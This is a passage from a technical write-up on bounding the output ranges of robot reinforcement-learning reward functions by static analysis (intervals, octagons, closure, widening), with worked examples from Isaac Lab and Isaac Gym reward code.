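| Shape | `value_at_margin` | True range | Range from intervals | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 2) | 2 |
| quadratic | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 1 |
| Gaussian | 0.1 | [0.1, 1] | [0.0001, 1] | 1.11 |
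| hyperbolic | 0.1 | [0.048, 1] | [0.048, 1] | 1 |

The quadratic and Gaussian shapes square the distance `d`, so a negative distance can no longer push the reward above 1. The Gaussian formula simplifies to 0.1^(d²). With `d` in [−2, 1], the square lies in [0, 4], which gives a reward range of [0.0001, 1]. The upper bound is exact, but the lower bound is too low because it comes from a distance of −2, which occurs only at the lower edge of the target, where the program returns 1. Partitioning gives the exact lower bound of 0.1.

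#### A bound that hides a bug

For the hyperbolic shape, intervals return the true range, and it agrees with the documented limits of 0 and 1. Yet the code has a bug. Outside the target, it computes

value = 1 / (1 + exp(d · scale)), with scale = arccosh(1 / value_at_margin)

Just beyond the edge, `d` is close to 0, so the exponential is close to 1 and the reward is close to 0.5. A robot that drifts slightly out of the target therefore loses half of this term at once, although the fall-off should be smooth. At the margin, the exponential is about 19.95 and the reward is 1/20.95, or about 0.048, instead of the 0.1 the user asked for.

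Arccosh is the inverse of cosh, the hyperbolic cosine, so this scale fits the formula 1/cosh(d · scale). That formula gives 1 at the edge and exactly 0.1 at the margin, as Tassa and colleagues describe for the original `tolerance`. The adapted version probably replaced the cosh by mistake. Correcting it would make the interval bound slightly worse, giving a computed range of [0.005, 1] against a true range of [0.1, 1], because cosh, like a square, has the same value at −2 and 2.

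A single range for the whole function can't show the jump, because the smallest interval containing 1 and everything from 0.048 to 0.5 also covers the gap between them. A partitioned analysis gives separate ranges, exactly 1 inside the target and at most 0.5 outside, so printing them before they are joined is a useful way to see the jump. Running the analysis on the single input `x` = 2 would also expose the wrong value at the margin.

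A similar curve without the jump appears in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), which trains a controller for the magnets of an experimental fusion device. One part of its reward depends on the distance between the plasma's actual and desired boundary. With the paper's settings, the formula becomes

reward = clip(2 / (1 + 19^(distance/8)), 0, 1)

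where the distance is in centimetres. The 2 in the numerator makes the reward reach 1 at a distance of zero, and the 19 makes it 2/20 = 0.1 at 8 centimetres. Episodes end when the distance exceeds 16 centimetres. On [0, 16], the distance occurs once and intervals give the exact range, [0.0055, 1] (worked by hand). According to the paper, distances of 8 centimetres or more correspond to a reward of 0.1, but the printed formula keeps falling beyond that point. The clip has no effect on distances that are zero or more. It does help an analyser that has no information about the sign of the distance, since it cuts the computed range from [0, 2] to [0, 1].

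#### Rewards based on tanh

*Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, from the robot-learning library Isaac Lab, does not clip its reward for moving a part of the robot to a commanded position. The reward is 1 − tanh(distance/std), where the positive constant `std` sets how quickly the reward falls as the distance grows. If the distance lies in [0, 1] metres and `std` is 0.2, the reward's range is [0.00009, 1], which interval analysis computes exactly (worked by hand).

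This depends on a distance never being negative. The code computes the distance with a PyTorch function for vector length, so the analyser needs a summary, a hand-written statement of what a library call can return. Without one, the analyser would allow the distance to be any real number, bound tanh between −1 and 1, and compute a reward range of [0, 2].

Isaac Lab's documentation gives the reward's range as [0, 1), but in exact arithmetic it is (0, 1], because a distance of zero earns exactly 1 and the reward approaches 0 at large distances without reaching it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the reward can also reach 0, because tanh rounds to 1 once its argument passes about 9. The difference is negligible for training, but a test that requires every reward to be below 1 would fail when the robot reaches its target exactly.

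## Joint-limit penalties and forward progress: octagons

Octagons did not improve the bound on `tolerance`, because a join discarded one of the two constraints that the analysis needed. They do better on another common reward term, the penalty for bending a joint too far. In Isaac Lab, each joint has a lower and an upper soft limit, and the function `joint_pos_limits` adds the overshoot below the lower limit to the overshoot above the upper one. For a single joint at position `q`, with limits of −2 and 2 radians, the code comes to this:

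```
below = -min(q + 2, 0)
above = max(q - 2, 0)
return below + above
```

If `q` lies in [−3, 3], each overshoot lies in [0, 1] and intervals give [0, 2] for the sum. But a joint can't be past both limits at once, so the true range is [0, 1] and the width ratio is 2 (worked by hand). The function adds up the penalties of all the joints, so for a robot with 12 such joints, intervals give [0, 24] when the true range is [0, 12].

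The worst-case ratio is 2, which occurs when the joint can go equally far past either limit. With limits of −2 and 2.9, intervals give [0, 1.1], while the true range is [0, 1].

### Constraints on pairs of variables

An octagon is the set of points that satisfy a list of constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. With two variables, such a set has at most eight sides, hence the name. The constraints can also limit single variables, because x ≤ c is the same as x + x ≤ 2c. Miné introduced the domain in a conference paper, *The Octagon Abstract Domain*. *The octagon abstract domain* (Miné, 2006), the longer journal version, adds tests on large programs and more precise transfer functions.

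Miné stores the constraints in a difference-bound matrix, a table that researchers were already using to verify systems with clocks. Each entry is an upper limit on the difference between two variables. Octagons also need limits on sums, so Miné gives every variable x a second row and column for −x. The sum x + y is then the difference between x and −y.

The first line of the joint penalty can serve as an example. The analyser treats `min` as an `if`. When `q` is at most −2, the program sets `below` to −2 − `q`. The guard adds the constraint `q` ≤ −2, and the assignment adds `below` + `q` = −2 as a pair of inequalities. With the lower limit of −3 from the input box, this gives the following matrix (worked by hand), in which each entry is the upper limit on the column's variable minus the row's:

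| | q | −q | below | −below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **q** | 0 | 6 | ∞ | 2 |
| **−q** | −4 | 0 | −2 | ∞ |
| **below** | ∞ | 2 | 0 | ∞ |
| **−below** | −2 | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |

The 6 stands for −`q` − `q` ≤ 6, or `q` ≥ −3. The entry −2 appears twice because `below` + `q` can be written as `below` − (−`q`) or as `q` − (−`below`). An infinite entry means the matrix has no constraint on that pair yet.

### Strong closure

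The matrix has no limit on `below` alone, although its constraints imply one. Closure is the operation that fills in such implied constraints. It treats each finite entry as the length of an arrow from the row's variable to the column's, and looks for the shortest path between every two variables. If v − u ≤ c and w − v ≤ d, then w − u ≤ c + d, so the length of any path is a valid limit. In the example, closure finds these paths (worked by hand):

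| Path | Length | New constraint |
|---|---|---|
| q → −q → below | 6 − 2 = 4 | below − q ≤ 4 |
| −below → q → below | −2 + 4 = 2 | 2 · below ≤ 2, so below ≤ 1 |
| below → −q → q | 2 − 4 = −2 | q − below ≤ −2 |
| below → q → −below | −2 + 2 = 0 | −2 · below ≤ 0, so below ≥ 0 |

The usual method is the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which tries each variable in turn as an intermediate stop between each pair of other variables. If it finds a loop of negative length, the constraints contradict each other and the program can never reach that point.

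Shortest paths are not enough for the other branch, where `q` is at least −2 and `below` is 0. The matrix there limits only single variables, with constraints including 2 · `q` ≤ 6 and 2 · `below` ≤ 0. These two imply that `below` + `q` ≤ 3, but no path gives this constraint, because one arrow runs from −`q` to `q`, the other runs from −`below` to `below`, and nothing connects them. Miné therefore adds a strengthening step, which concludes from 2x ≤ c and 2y ≤ d that x + y ≤ (c + d)/2. Here the bound is (6 + 0)/2 = 3.

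A matrix is strongly closed when neither step can tighten it. Miné proves that, for real variables and a non-empty octagon, each finite limit in such a matrix is as tight as possible, because some point of the octagon reaches it. Integer variables need an extra rounding step, and the exact algorithm for them is slower.

### Deriving the bound of 1

To join two octagons, the analyser takes the larger of each pair of matching entries. If it strongly closes both matrices beforehand, the result is the smallest octagon that contains both. For the first line of the penalty, the join gives these limits (worked by hand):

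| Quantity | Branch with q ≤ −2 | Branch with q ≥ −2 | After the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | [−3, −2] | [−2, 3] | [−3, 3] |
| below | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] |
| below + q | −2 | [−2, 3] | [−2, 3] |
| below − q | [2, 4] | [−3, 2] | [−3, 4] |

The upper limit on `below` + `q` matters because, after the join, the octagon allows a sum of at most 3, while the separate limits on `below` and `q` would allow 4. If the analyser skipped the strengthening step before the join, the middle column would have no limit on the sum, and the join would lose the constraint.

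The second line also has two branches. When `q` is at least 2, the program sets `above` to `q` − 2. Substituting this into `below` + `q` ≤ 3 gives `below` + `above` ≤ 1. When `q` is at most 2, `above` is 0 and `below` is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. The constraint holds in both branches, so it still holds after the join. Neither overshoot is negative, so the sum lies in [0, 1], which is the true range.

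The octagon still includes some impossible states, such as `q` = 2.5 with both overshoots equal to 0.5. They don't widen the computed range here, because the overshoots also sum to 1. The same derivation gives the true range for any joint range and any pair of limits inside it.

### Storing the sum in a variable

The derivation bounds `below` + `above`, but the program also has to store the sum in a variable, say `total`. The relation `total` = `below` + `above` involves three variables, so an octagon can't express it. The octagon domain has exact transfer functions only for assignments that set a variable to a constant interval, or to plus or minus another variable plus a constant interval.

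For other assignments, Miné gives three rules. The simplest one evaluates the expression with intervals. A more precise rule, for weighted sums of variables, also limits the difference between the new variable and each old one. In the example, `total` − `below` equals `above`, so it is at most 1, and so is `total` − `above`. Closure can then add three constraints:

(total − below) + (below + above) + (total − above) ≤ 1 + 1 + 1

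The left side simplifies to 2 · `total`, so `total` is at most 1.5. The most precise rule temporarily converts the octagon to a polyhedron, which can express the relation, and gives an upper bound of 1. This rule can take exponential time, and Miné does not use it in actual analyses.

Isaac Lab's code has a further complication, because it adds the upper overshoot to the variable that already holds the lower one. This overwrites `below`, so closure can no longer use the constraint on `below` + `above`. The results for one joint are as follows (worked by hand):

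| Rule for the last addition | Range of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] |
| Rule for weighted sums, overwriting `below` | [0, 2] |
| Rule for weighted sums, with a new variable | [0, 1.5] |
| Conversion to a polyhedron | [0, 1] |
| Copying the limits on `below` + `above` from the matrix | [0, 1] |

The last row is a remedy that takes little computation. If an expression is just the sum or difference of two variables, the strongly closed matrix already contains its exact limits for that octagon, so the analyser can copy them. Without such a rule, an octagon analysis of the actual code would be no better than an interval analysis, even though it had derived the right constraint one line earlier.

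This is an instance of a general problem. Monniaux (2008) points out in *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Linear Constraints* that a chain of transfer functions can be imprecise even if each is the best possible for its own line. His method instead translates a whole block of loop-free linear code into one logical formula and computes the best output limits from it. These limits are functions of the input limits, so the analyser can reuse them for other input boxes. For the joint penalty with `q` in [a, b], the upper limit would be max(0, −2 − a, b − 2) (worked by hand).

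Rewriting the code is simpler still. The expression `max(-2 - q, q - 2, 0)` always returns the same penalty as the original code, and intervals give its exact range, as they did for the version of `tolerance` without branches. Isaac Lab's penalty for joint speed already avoids the problem. It takes the absolute value of the speed, subtracts the limit and clips the result to [0, 1], with a comment that the clipping is to avoid huge penalties. The speed occurs only once, so intervals are exact.

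### The cost of octagons

For n variables, the matrix has 4n² entries. Strong closure is the slowest operation, taking time proportional to n³. *Making Numerical Program Analysis Fast* (Singh, Püschel and Vechev, 2015) gives a count of 16n³ + 22n² + 6n operations for the standard version, which is 648 for the three variables of a single joint. A single octagon for 12 joints would have 36 variables and need 775,224 operations, while 12 separate octagons need only 7,776. Separate octagons lose no precision here, because the penalty for one joint doesn't depend on the position of another.

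Astrée, the analyser of C programs whose results on partitioning appeared earlier, splits variables into small groups in the same way. It groups variables that occur together in the same block of code, and a group has three or four variables on average. Miné ran Astrée on six embedded programs with and without octagons, keeping all its other domains on:

| Lines of code | False alarms without octagons | False alarms with octagons | Time without octagons | Time with octagons |
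|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 s | 3.1 s |
| 9,500 | 8 | 8 | 75 s | 160 s |
| 70,000 | 58 | 0 | 3 h 17 min | 1 h 16 min |
| 70,000 | 4 | 4 | 18 min | 30 min |
| 226,000 | 165 | 1 | 7 h 28 min | 6 h 36 min |
| 400,000 | 804 | 0 | 20 h 31 min | 13 h 52 min |

In the three programs where octagons removed alarms, they also made the analysis faster. Each pass over the program took longer, but the analysis of the main loop needed fewer passes.

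The number of alarms did not change for the two smallest programs, which are the closest in size to reward code. But Miné also counted the groups for which the octagon gave a tighter limit on some variable than intervals did, at least once during the analysis. These made up 85 per cent of the groups in the 370-line program and 41 to 57 per cent in the others. This share is probably more relevant to computing ranges than the number of alarms, though it doesn't show how much tighter the limits were.

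#### Faster algorithms

Singh and colleagues later sped up octagon analysis by halving the number of operations in closure, rearranging the code to suit modern processors and automatically splitting octagons into groups of variables with no constraints between them. In tests with four existing analysers, these changes cut the time spent on octagons by a factor of up to 146 and the total analysis time by a factor of up to 18.7.

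The automatic splitting may help less with reward code, because every input usually has finite limits. Strengthening combines these limits into constraints between unrelated joints, such as q₁ + q₂ ≤ 6, which add no information but connect groups that would otherwise be separate. *Sparsity Preserving Algorithms for Octagons* (2016) uses a weaker form of closure that keeps more of the matrix empty without losing precision. This made the octagon domain at least ten times faster in Verasco, an analyser with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

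Another approach avoids repeating the whole closure after a small change. *Incrementally Closing Octagons* (2016) gives algorithms that restore strong closure in time proportional to n² after adding one constraint. In *muRelBench* (2024), however, an incremental algorithm was faster than the full Floyd–Warshall algorithm on one small program and slower on another. For a reward function with a few dozen variables, either should be fast enough.

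### Forward progress

Many reward functions for walking robots reward progress, measured as (x′ − x)/dt, where x is the robot's old position, x′ is its new position and dt is the length of a time step. With both positions in [−100, 100] metres and a step of 0.05 seconds, interval arithmetic gives [−4000, 4000] (worked by hand). By Moore's theorem, this is the exact range for the input box, because each position occurs only once in the expression. The range is unrealistically wide because the box allows a robot to cross 200 metres in one step.

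An input octagon can exclude such jumps. Suppose the robot moves at most 0.5 metres per step, so x′ − x ≤ 0.5 and x − x′ ≤ 0.5. The analyser can read these limits from the matrix and divide them by 0.05, which gives [−10, 10].

The limit of 0.5 metres has to come from outside the reward code, which receives the two positions but doesn't determine how far apart they are. It could come from a line in the simulator that clips the speed, as in the pendulum task, or from an engineer's knowledge of the motors. The resulting bound adds little information, because 0.5 metres per step is the same as 10 metres per second. It is still useful when a designer wants to compare the size of the progress term with the sizes of other terms in the reward.

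A reset can break this assumption. For example, a simulator may return a fallen robot from x = 80 to the starting line at x = 0. If the reward code compares the positions before and after the reset, the reward for that step is −1,600.

#### Unequal coefficients

The result also depends on how the code is written. Suppose the program stores x′ − x in a variable d, and the analyser uses Miné's rule for weighted sums instead of copying the limit on x′ − x to d. The rule gives d − x′ ≤ 100 and d + x ≤ 100. Adding these to x′ − x ≤ 0.5 gives 2d ≤ 200.5, so the limit on d is 100.25 instead of 0.5. Miné describes the same weakness in an example where the octagon contains Y − Z ≥ 0, but the rule doesn't produce X ≥ 0 after the assignment X = Y − Z.

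Copying the limit works only when the two coefficients are equal in size. If the program divides each position by 0.05 before subtracting, it stores two new variables, p = 20x and p′ = 20x′. An octagon can't express a relation such as p = 20x, so the rule for weighted sums uses only the interval for x and bounds p − x to [−1900, 1900]. The analysis therefore loses most of the information about the distance moved.

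Something similar happens in rewards that multiply the new position by the discount factor, as in 0.99x′ − x. Designers use this form because it adds guidance without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. The table compares the variants under the assumption that the robot moves at most 0.5 metres per step (worked by hand):

| Reward | True range | Intervals | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|
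| (x′ − x)/0.05, copying the limit | ±10 | ±4000 | ±10 |
| (x′ − x)/0.05, rule for weighted sums | ±10 | ±4000 | ±2005 |
| p′ − p, dividing first | ±10 | ±4000 | ±3800.5 |
| 0.99x′ − x | ±1.495 | ±199 | ±100.25 |

Small changes to the code or the assumptions fix the last two rows. If the engineer states the assumption as a limit of 10 on p′ − p, the analyser can copy it directly. Writing the last reward as (x′ − x) − 0.01x′ separates out x′ − x, a difference with equal coefficients, and gives a bound of ±(0.5 + 1) = ±1.5. Polyhedra allow any coefficients, so they need neither change.

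### Progress towards a target

In Isaac Gym, an older simulator from NVIDIA, the reward for a four-legged robot called Ant measures progress towards a target 1,000 metres away. The robotics library Rofunc has a copy of the code, which defines the robot's potential as minus its horizontal distance to the target, divided by the time step dt. The progress reward is the new potential minus the old one.

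By the triangle inequality, moving 0.5 metres changes a robot's distance to the target by at most 0.5 metres. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the progress reward therefore lies in [−10, 10]. An octagon can derive part of this result when the robot moves along a line and the target is at 0, so that the old distance is |x| and the new one is |x′|. It can't express `dist` = |x|, but after joining the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, it keeps the constraints `dist` ≥ x and `dist` ≥ −x. Miné illustrates their use with a program that computes |x| for x in [−100, 100] and then tests whether the result is at most 69. When the test succeeds, the octagon narrows x to its exact range, [−69, 69].

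In the progress reward, the same constraints imply that the new distance is at most the old one plus 0.5. When x′ is positive, for example, the new distance is x′, which is at most x + 0.5, and x is at most the old distance. The constraints don't imply that the old distance is at most the new one plus 0.5, because the join loses the fact that `dist` is no larger than |x|. The octagon therefore allows an old distance of 100 with x = 0. The computed reward range is [−10, 2000], with an exact lower limit and an upper limit 200 times too high (worked by hand).

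Partitioning on the sign of x recovers the exact range. The domain in *An Abstract Domain to Infer Octagonal Constraints with Absolute Value* (Chen, Liu and colleagues) can express the missing constraint, `dist` ≤ |x|, so it may be another option.

Neither works for Ant, which moves in a plane. Its distance to the target is the square root of a sum of squares, and the standard transfer functions for squares and square roots use only each variable's interval. If both coordinates lie in [−100, 100], the distance lies between 900 and about 1,104.5 metres, so intervals bound the progress reward by about ±4,091 (worked by hand). The octagon constraints on how far each coordinate moves don't tighten this bound. Polyhedra don't help either, because no domain of linear constraints derives the triangle inequality for Euclidean distances by itself.

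A summary that gives only the range of each distance would not help either. The analyser needs a summary that relates two calls to the distance function and bounds the difference between their results by the distance between their inputs. In Ant, the reward function receives the old and new potentials as inputs, so an engineer can prove the limit of 10 by hand and supply it as an octagon constraint on those two inputs. Resets shouldn't violate the constraint, because the code resets the stored potential to match the robot's starting position.

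## A reward for time with the foot in the air: stored variables, loops and widening

For Ant's progress reward, an engineer could supply a limit on the two stored potentials by hand. It is harder to limit a stored variable that depends on everything since the last reset. ANYmal, another four-legged robot, has a walking task in Isaac Gym with a reward for the time each foot spends in the air. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the robot in simulation and then ran the result on the real machine. They included this reward to encourage longer steps, which look better. Rofunc has a copy of the task's code. For one foot, with shorter names and without the weight, it comes to this:

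```
landed = (air > 0) and contact
air = air + 0.02
reward = air - 0.5 if landed else 0
if contact: air = 0
```

The variable `air` counts the seconds since the foot last touched the ground. The reward term is 0.2 if the foot lands when `air` is 0.7, and -0.2 if it lands when `air` is 0.3. The formula that Rudin and colleagues print for this term omits the condition that the foot has just landed, so a bound has to be derived from the code. The full code also sets the term to zero when the robot's commanded speed is close to zero, but this doesn't change the range.

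The task's configuration sets the length of a step and of an episode. Rudin and colleagues choose actions 50 times per second, with four simulation steps of 0.005 seconds for each action, and end an episode after 20 seconds. The walking task in Isaac Lab's *Hydra Configuration System* uses the same values. These settings give a maximum of 1,000 steps, but the code resets the robot when its step counter reaches the maximum minus 1, so the last step of an episode is step 999, at 19.98 seconds.

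If `contact` can be true or false at every step, the true range for one foot is [−0.46, 19.48] (worked out by hand). The maximum occurs when the foot stays up for the whole episode and lands on the last step. The minimum occurs on the shortest hop that counts as a landing, which brings the counter to 0.04. A robot might reach the maximum with one foot by standing on the other three, but it could hardly do so with all four at once.

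### Fixed-point iteration

The reward program has no loop, but `air` survives from one call to the next. To bound the reward, the analyser needs limits on `air` at the start of a call, and these depend on all the earlier calls. It therefore has to analyse the simulator's step loop as well:

```
air = 0; n = 0
repeat:
    n = n + 1
    (the four lines above, with either value of contact)
    if n >= 999 or the robot has fallen: air = 0; n = 0
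```

The aim is to find an invariant at the head of the loop, meaning a statement that holds every time execution reaches that point. Fixed-point iteration searches for one by repetition. It starts with the abstract state X₀ before the first step, and each pass computes

Xₖ₊₁ = X₀ joined with the result of running the loop body on Xₖ

The search ends when a pass changes nothing. The final state, called a fixed point, covers the variables' values at the start of the loop, and a step from any values it covers leads to values it also covers. By induction, it covers the values at the loop head after any number of steps.

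For `air`, the passes give [0, 0], [0, 0.02], [0, 0.04] and so on without end. The episode limit keeps the interval for `n` within [0, 998], but it doesn't bound `air`, because an interval state combines every value of `n` with every value of `air`. The state therefore includes an episode that has just begun (`n` = 0) with a foot that has already been up for 19.96 seconds. The next step takes `air` to 19.98, the one after that to 20, and so on.

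### Widening and narrowing

Widening forces the search to end. After each pass, the analyser compares the new limits with the old ones and replaces any limit that has moved outwards with infinity. Each limit can make this jump only once, so the search ends after a few passes. In the step loop, the intervals develop as follows (worked by hand):

| Stage | `air` | `n` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
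| After one pass | [0, 0.02] | [0, 1] |
| After widening | [0, ∞) | [0, ∞) |
| After narrowing | [0, ∞) | [0, 998] |

The widened state is a fixed point, because another pass gives [0, ∞) for both variables if the analyser ignores the episode limit, and smaller ranges if it doesn't. In narrowing, the analyser runs the loop body once more from the widened state and replaces infinite bounds with any finite ones it finds. The result is still sound, because the loop body produces it from a state that already covers every case.

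Narrowing works for `n` because the loop tests it. A run continues without a reset only if `n` is at most 998, and a reset sets `n` to 0. No test in the program gives `air` an upper limit. The program tests only whether `air` is positive, and sets it to 0 on contact or after a reset. If the foot stays up, the interval for `air` goes from [0, ∞) to [0.02, ∞). Joining that interval with 0 gives [0, ∞) again, so the computed range of the reward for a landing is [−0.48, ∞).

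The upper limit is missing because of the interval domain, not widening. If an interval invariant had a finite upper limit A for `air`, one more step would take `air` to A + 0.02, so no such invariant exists. Gawlitza and Monniaux avoid widening and compute the smallest invariant that the domain can express at the loop heads, but with intervals their method would also find no upper limit here. To get one, the invariant has to relate `air` to something else that has a limit.

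### Air time never exceeds elapsed time

The obvious candidate is the time since the last reset, because a foot can't have been in the air for longer than the episode has lasted. Octagons can express this, but not in the form that the code uses. The program counts air time in seconds and elapsed time in steps, so the relation is `air` ≤ 0.02 · `n`, with unequal coefficients. The simplest fix is to analyse a copy of the program in which a variable `a` counts the steps a foot has spent in the air, and to multiply by 0.02 when computing the reward. The relation becomes `a` ≤ `n`, and the octagon develops like this (worked by hand):

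| Quantity | Start | After one pass | After widening | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, ∞) | [0, 998] |
| n | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, ∞) | [0, 998] |
| a − n | 0 | [−1, 0] | (−∞, 0] | [−998, 0] |
| a + n | 0 | [0, 2] | [0, ∞) | [0, 1996] |

Widening drops most of the upper limits but keeps `a` − `n` ≤ 0, because the first pass doesn't change it. Each step raises `n` by 1 and either raises `a` by 1 or sets it to 0, and a reset sets both to 0. Narrowing then recovers `n` ≤ 998 from the episode test, and closure combines the two constraints into `a` ≤ 998. During the next step, `a` is at most 999, or 19.98 seconds.

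The counters are whole numbers, so the test `a > 0` also means that `a` is at least 1. The octagon therefore gives the exact range at both ends:

| Analysis of one foot (worked by hand) | Range of the reward |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [−0.48, ∞) |
| Octagon, both times in seconds | [−0.48, 19.5] |
| Octagon, both times in steps | [−0.46, 19.48] |
| True range | [−0.46, 19.48] |

The middle option also measures elapsed time in seconds, using an extra variable `t`. It is slightly loose because the test `t < 19.98` lets through real values just below 19.98, which the next step takes to almost 20. Rounding is a more serious problem. According to *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, Astrée's octagons rely on replacing floating-point expressions with weighted sums whose coefficients are intervals. If those intervals allow a small rounding error in each addition,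 the limit on `air` − `t` grows slightly with every pass, so widening removes the limit. Counting in steps avoids this because additions of small whole numbers are exact.

Miné gives a similar example, in which a random walk moves one place up or down at each of m steps. The octagon analysis shows that the position never exceeds the number of steps taken in either direction, so it stays between −m and m whatever the value of m. An analyser could likewise leave the episode length as a variable and prove that air time never exceeds it.

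Relations of this kind also matter in practice. Astrée targets flight-control software, which has large loops that run for billions of iterations and thousands of variables that keep their values between iterations, much like a simulator's step loop. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that intervals were among the first domains in Astrée, and that relations between variables are necessary at only a few places. One of its examples is a precise loop invariant that tightens the limits on single variables, as happens here.

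The bound of 19.48 is large compared with the rest of the reward. Rudin and colleagues weight this term by 2 times the length of a time step, so a single landing could earn up to 0.78. The robot can earn at most 0.02 per time step for matching its commanded forward and sideways speed, so one very late landing could earn as much as 39 time steps of perfect tracking. A bound on one time step doesn't show whether such a landing earns more than many ordinary landings, because that depends on the total over an episode.

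### Why closing the octagon can prevent termination

In the octagon domain, if the analyser closes the matrix after widening and uses the result in the next widening, closure may restore a limit that widening has just deleted.

For example, suppose a two-legged robot walks along a line. Its left foot starts at 0 and its right foot within 1 metre of it. At each step, the robot moves one foot to any point within 1 metre of the other. It can walk as far as it likes, so the only useful invariant is that the feet stay within 1 metre of each other. If the analyser closes the matrix after every widening, the upper limits develop as follows (worked by hand):

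| Pass | Left foot | Right foot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

In the first pass, the left foot may land 1 metre beyond the right one, at position 2. This raises the left foot's upper limit, so widening deletes that limit. But the matrix still contains the constraints that the right foot is at position 1 or less and that the left foot is at most 1 metre ahead of it. Closure adds these two constraints together and restores a limit of 2 on the left foot. The same happens to the right foot in the second pass, and the analysis never ends.

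Without the extra closure, the limit for the left foot stays infinite after the first pass. The second pass deletes the limit for the right foot, and the third changes nothing. Miné proves that the analysis always ends if the analyser leaves the widened matrix as it is. The analyser can still close the new matrix before comparing it with the old one, and should, because this improves precision. Miné adds that an earlier paper on a similar domain missed the problem and assumed every matrix was closed.

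The air-time loop happens to be safe either way. After widening, neither counter has an upper limit, so closure can't restore one. This isn't guaranteed for other programs.

### Loops with a fixed number of repeats

Widening is unnecessary for a loop that always runs a small, fixed number of times. ANYmal has 12 joints, and the reward program adds up the squares of their 12 torques to penalise effort. PyTorch does this in one call, but in plain code it would be a loop:

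```
total = 0
for i in range(12):
    total = total + torque[i]**2
```

The simulator clips each torque to [−80, 80], so each square lies in [0, 6400]. If the analyser widens this loop, `total` goes from [0, 0] to [0, 6400] to [0, ∞). Narrowing recovers the limit on `i` but not on `total`, for the same reason as before. Octagons can't express the relation needed to bound `total`, which is `total` ≤ 6400 · `i`, because they only allow coefficients of −1, 0 and 1.

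Unrolling replaces the loop with 12 copies of its body. Intervals then give [0, 76800] (worked by hand), which is exact because each torque occurs only once. The sum over ANYmal's four feet works the same way. With the octagon's range for each foot, the total air-time reward for one step lies in [−1.84, 77.92] before weighting. This is the true range for the input box, although reaching the upper end would require the robot to hover for 20 seconds.

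The analyser could also unroll the step loop, since an episode has at most 999 steps. It would keep a separate interval state for each value of `n`, which is a form of partitioning. After `n` steps, `air` lies in [0, 0.02 · `n`], so its largest value during any step is 19.98, and intervals alone give an upper bound of 19.48. A reset returns to the first state, where both variables are 0, and adds no new states. Unrolling requires 999 analyses of the reward program, whereas the octagon needs only a few passes. It also doesn't work if the episode length is unknown.

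### Running averages and thresholds

In the air-time loop, no finite interval is invariant. For other stored variables, one exists but plain widening skips past it. Suppose a reward program smooths a signal `r`, which lies in [0, 1], by keeping a running average:

```
x = 0.9*x + 0.1*r
```

If `x` starts at 0, fixed-point iteration gives upper bounds of 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 in the first three passes. After k passes, the bound is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which approaches 1 without reaching it. Widening replaces the bound with infinity, and narrowing can't make it finite again because 0.9 times infinity is still infinity.

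The interval [0, 1] is an invariant, since 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 1 = 1. Widening with thresholds can find it. When a limit moves, the analyser raises or lowers it to the next candidate in a list instead of going straight to infinity. With a threshold at 1, the upper limit goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. This is the tightest closed interval possible, because `x` can get arbitrarily close to 1. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, list this kind of widening among the main novelties of Astrée.

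The threshold doesn't have to be exactly right. Any limit T of at least 1 is stable, because 0.9T + 0.1 is then no larger than T. If the only threshold is 10, the analyser first gets [0, 10], and further passes give [0, 9.1], [0, 8.29] and so on. Each of these bounds is sound, so the analyser can stop after any pass. After 20 passes, the bound is [0, 2.09] (worked by hand). For the air-time counter, thresholds only delay widening to infinity, because T + 0.02 is larger than T for every T.

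Adding a threshold slightly above 1 works better in practice. Because of rounding, an analyser that starts from the interval [0, 1] computes an upper bound slightly above 1 and concludes that the interval isn't stable. With a threshold of 1.001, the next pass gives an upper bound of about 1.0009, which leaves enough room for rounding.

Blanchet and colleagues also list delayed widening, in which the analyser runs some ordinary passes before it starts to widen. This helps when a loop settles after a few steps, but the running average never settles. Gawlitza and Monniaux warn that delays and thresholds help in many practical cases but are easy to defeat. They also point out that with widening, a stronger assumption about the input can lead to a weaker result. For the running average, plain widening gives [0, ∞) if `x` starts at exactly 0, but if `x` may start anywhere in [0, 1], the first pass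 gives [0, 1] again and the analysis ends with the exact range. An engineer who suspects that a stored variable stays in some interval can therefore use that interval as the starting state. If it contains the real starting value and the first pass stays inside it, the interval is an invariant.

#### The usual way to write it

Programmers often write a running average as `x = x + 0.1*(r - x)`. This equals 0.9x + 0.1r, but `x` occurs twice, which causes the dependency problem. With `x` and `r` both in [0, 1], intervals give [0, 1] + 0.1 · [−1, 1] = [−0.1, 1.1], so [0, 1] is not stable. No other finite interval is stable either, and the bound becomes (−∞, ∞) whatever the widening thresholds (worked by hand). Collecting the terms into 0.9x + 0.1r keeps [0, 1] stable. Astrée can manipulate expressions symbolically to make its transfer functions more precise, which could be used for a rewrite like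 this one.

Smoothing filters that use the last two values of `x` are harder to bound. The filter may be stable even though no box of intervals is, because the limits on each value keep widening the limits on the other. Astrée has a separate domain for such filters, which encloses the pair of values in an ellipse.

### Capping the reward in the code

Isaac Lab has two versions of the air-time reward, which Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces in a page of notes on the settings for the H1, a humanoid robot. The general version pays the air time minus a threshold when a foot lands, like the ANYmal task, and has no upper limit. The version for two-legged robots pays at every step in which exactly one foot is on the ground. It takes the shorter of two times, how long that foot has been down and how long the other has been up, and then caps the result. For one step, it comes to this:

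```
reward = min(time_down, time_up) if one_foot_down else 0
reward = min(reward, 0.4)
```

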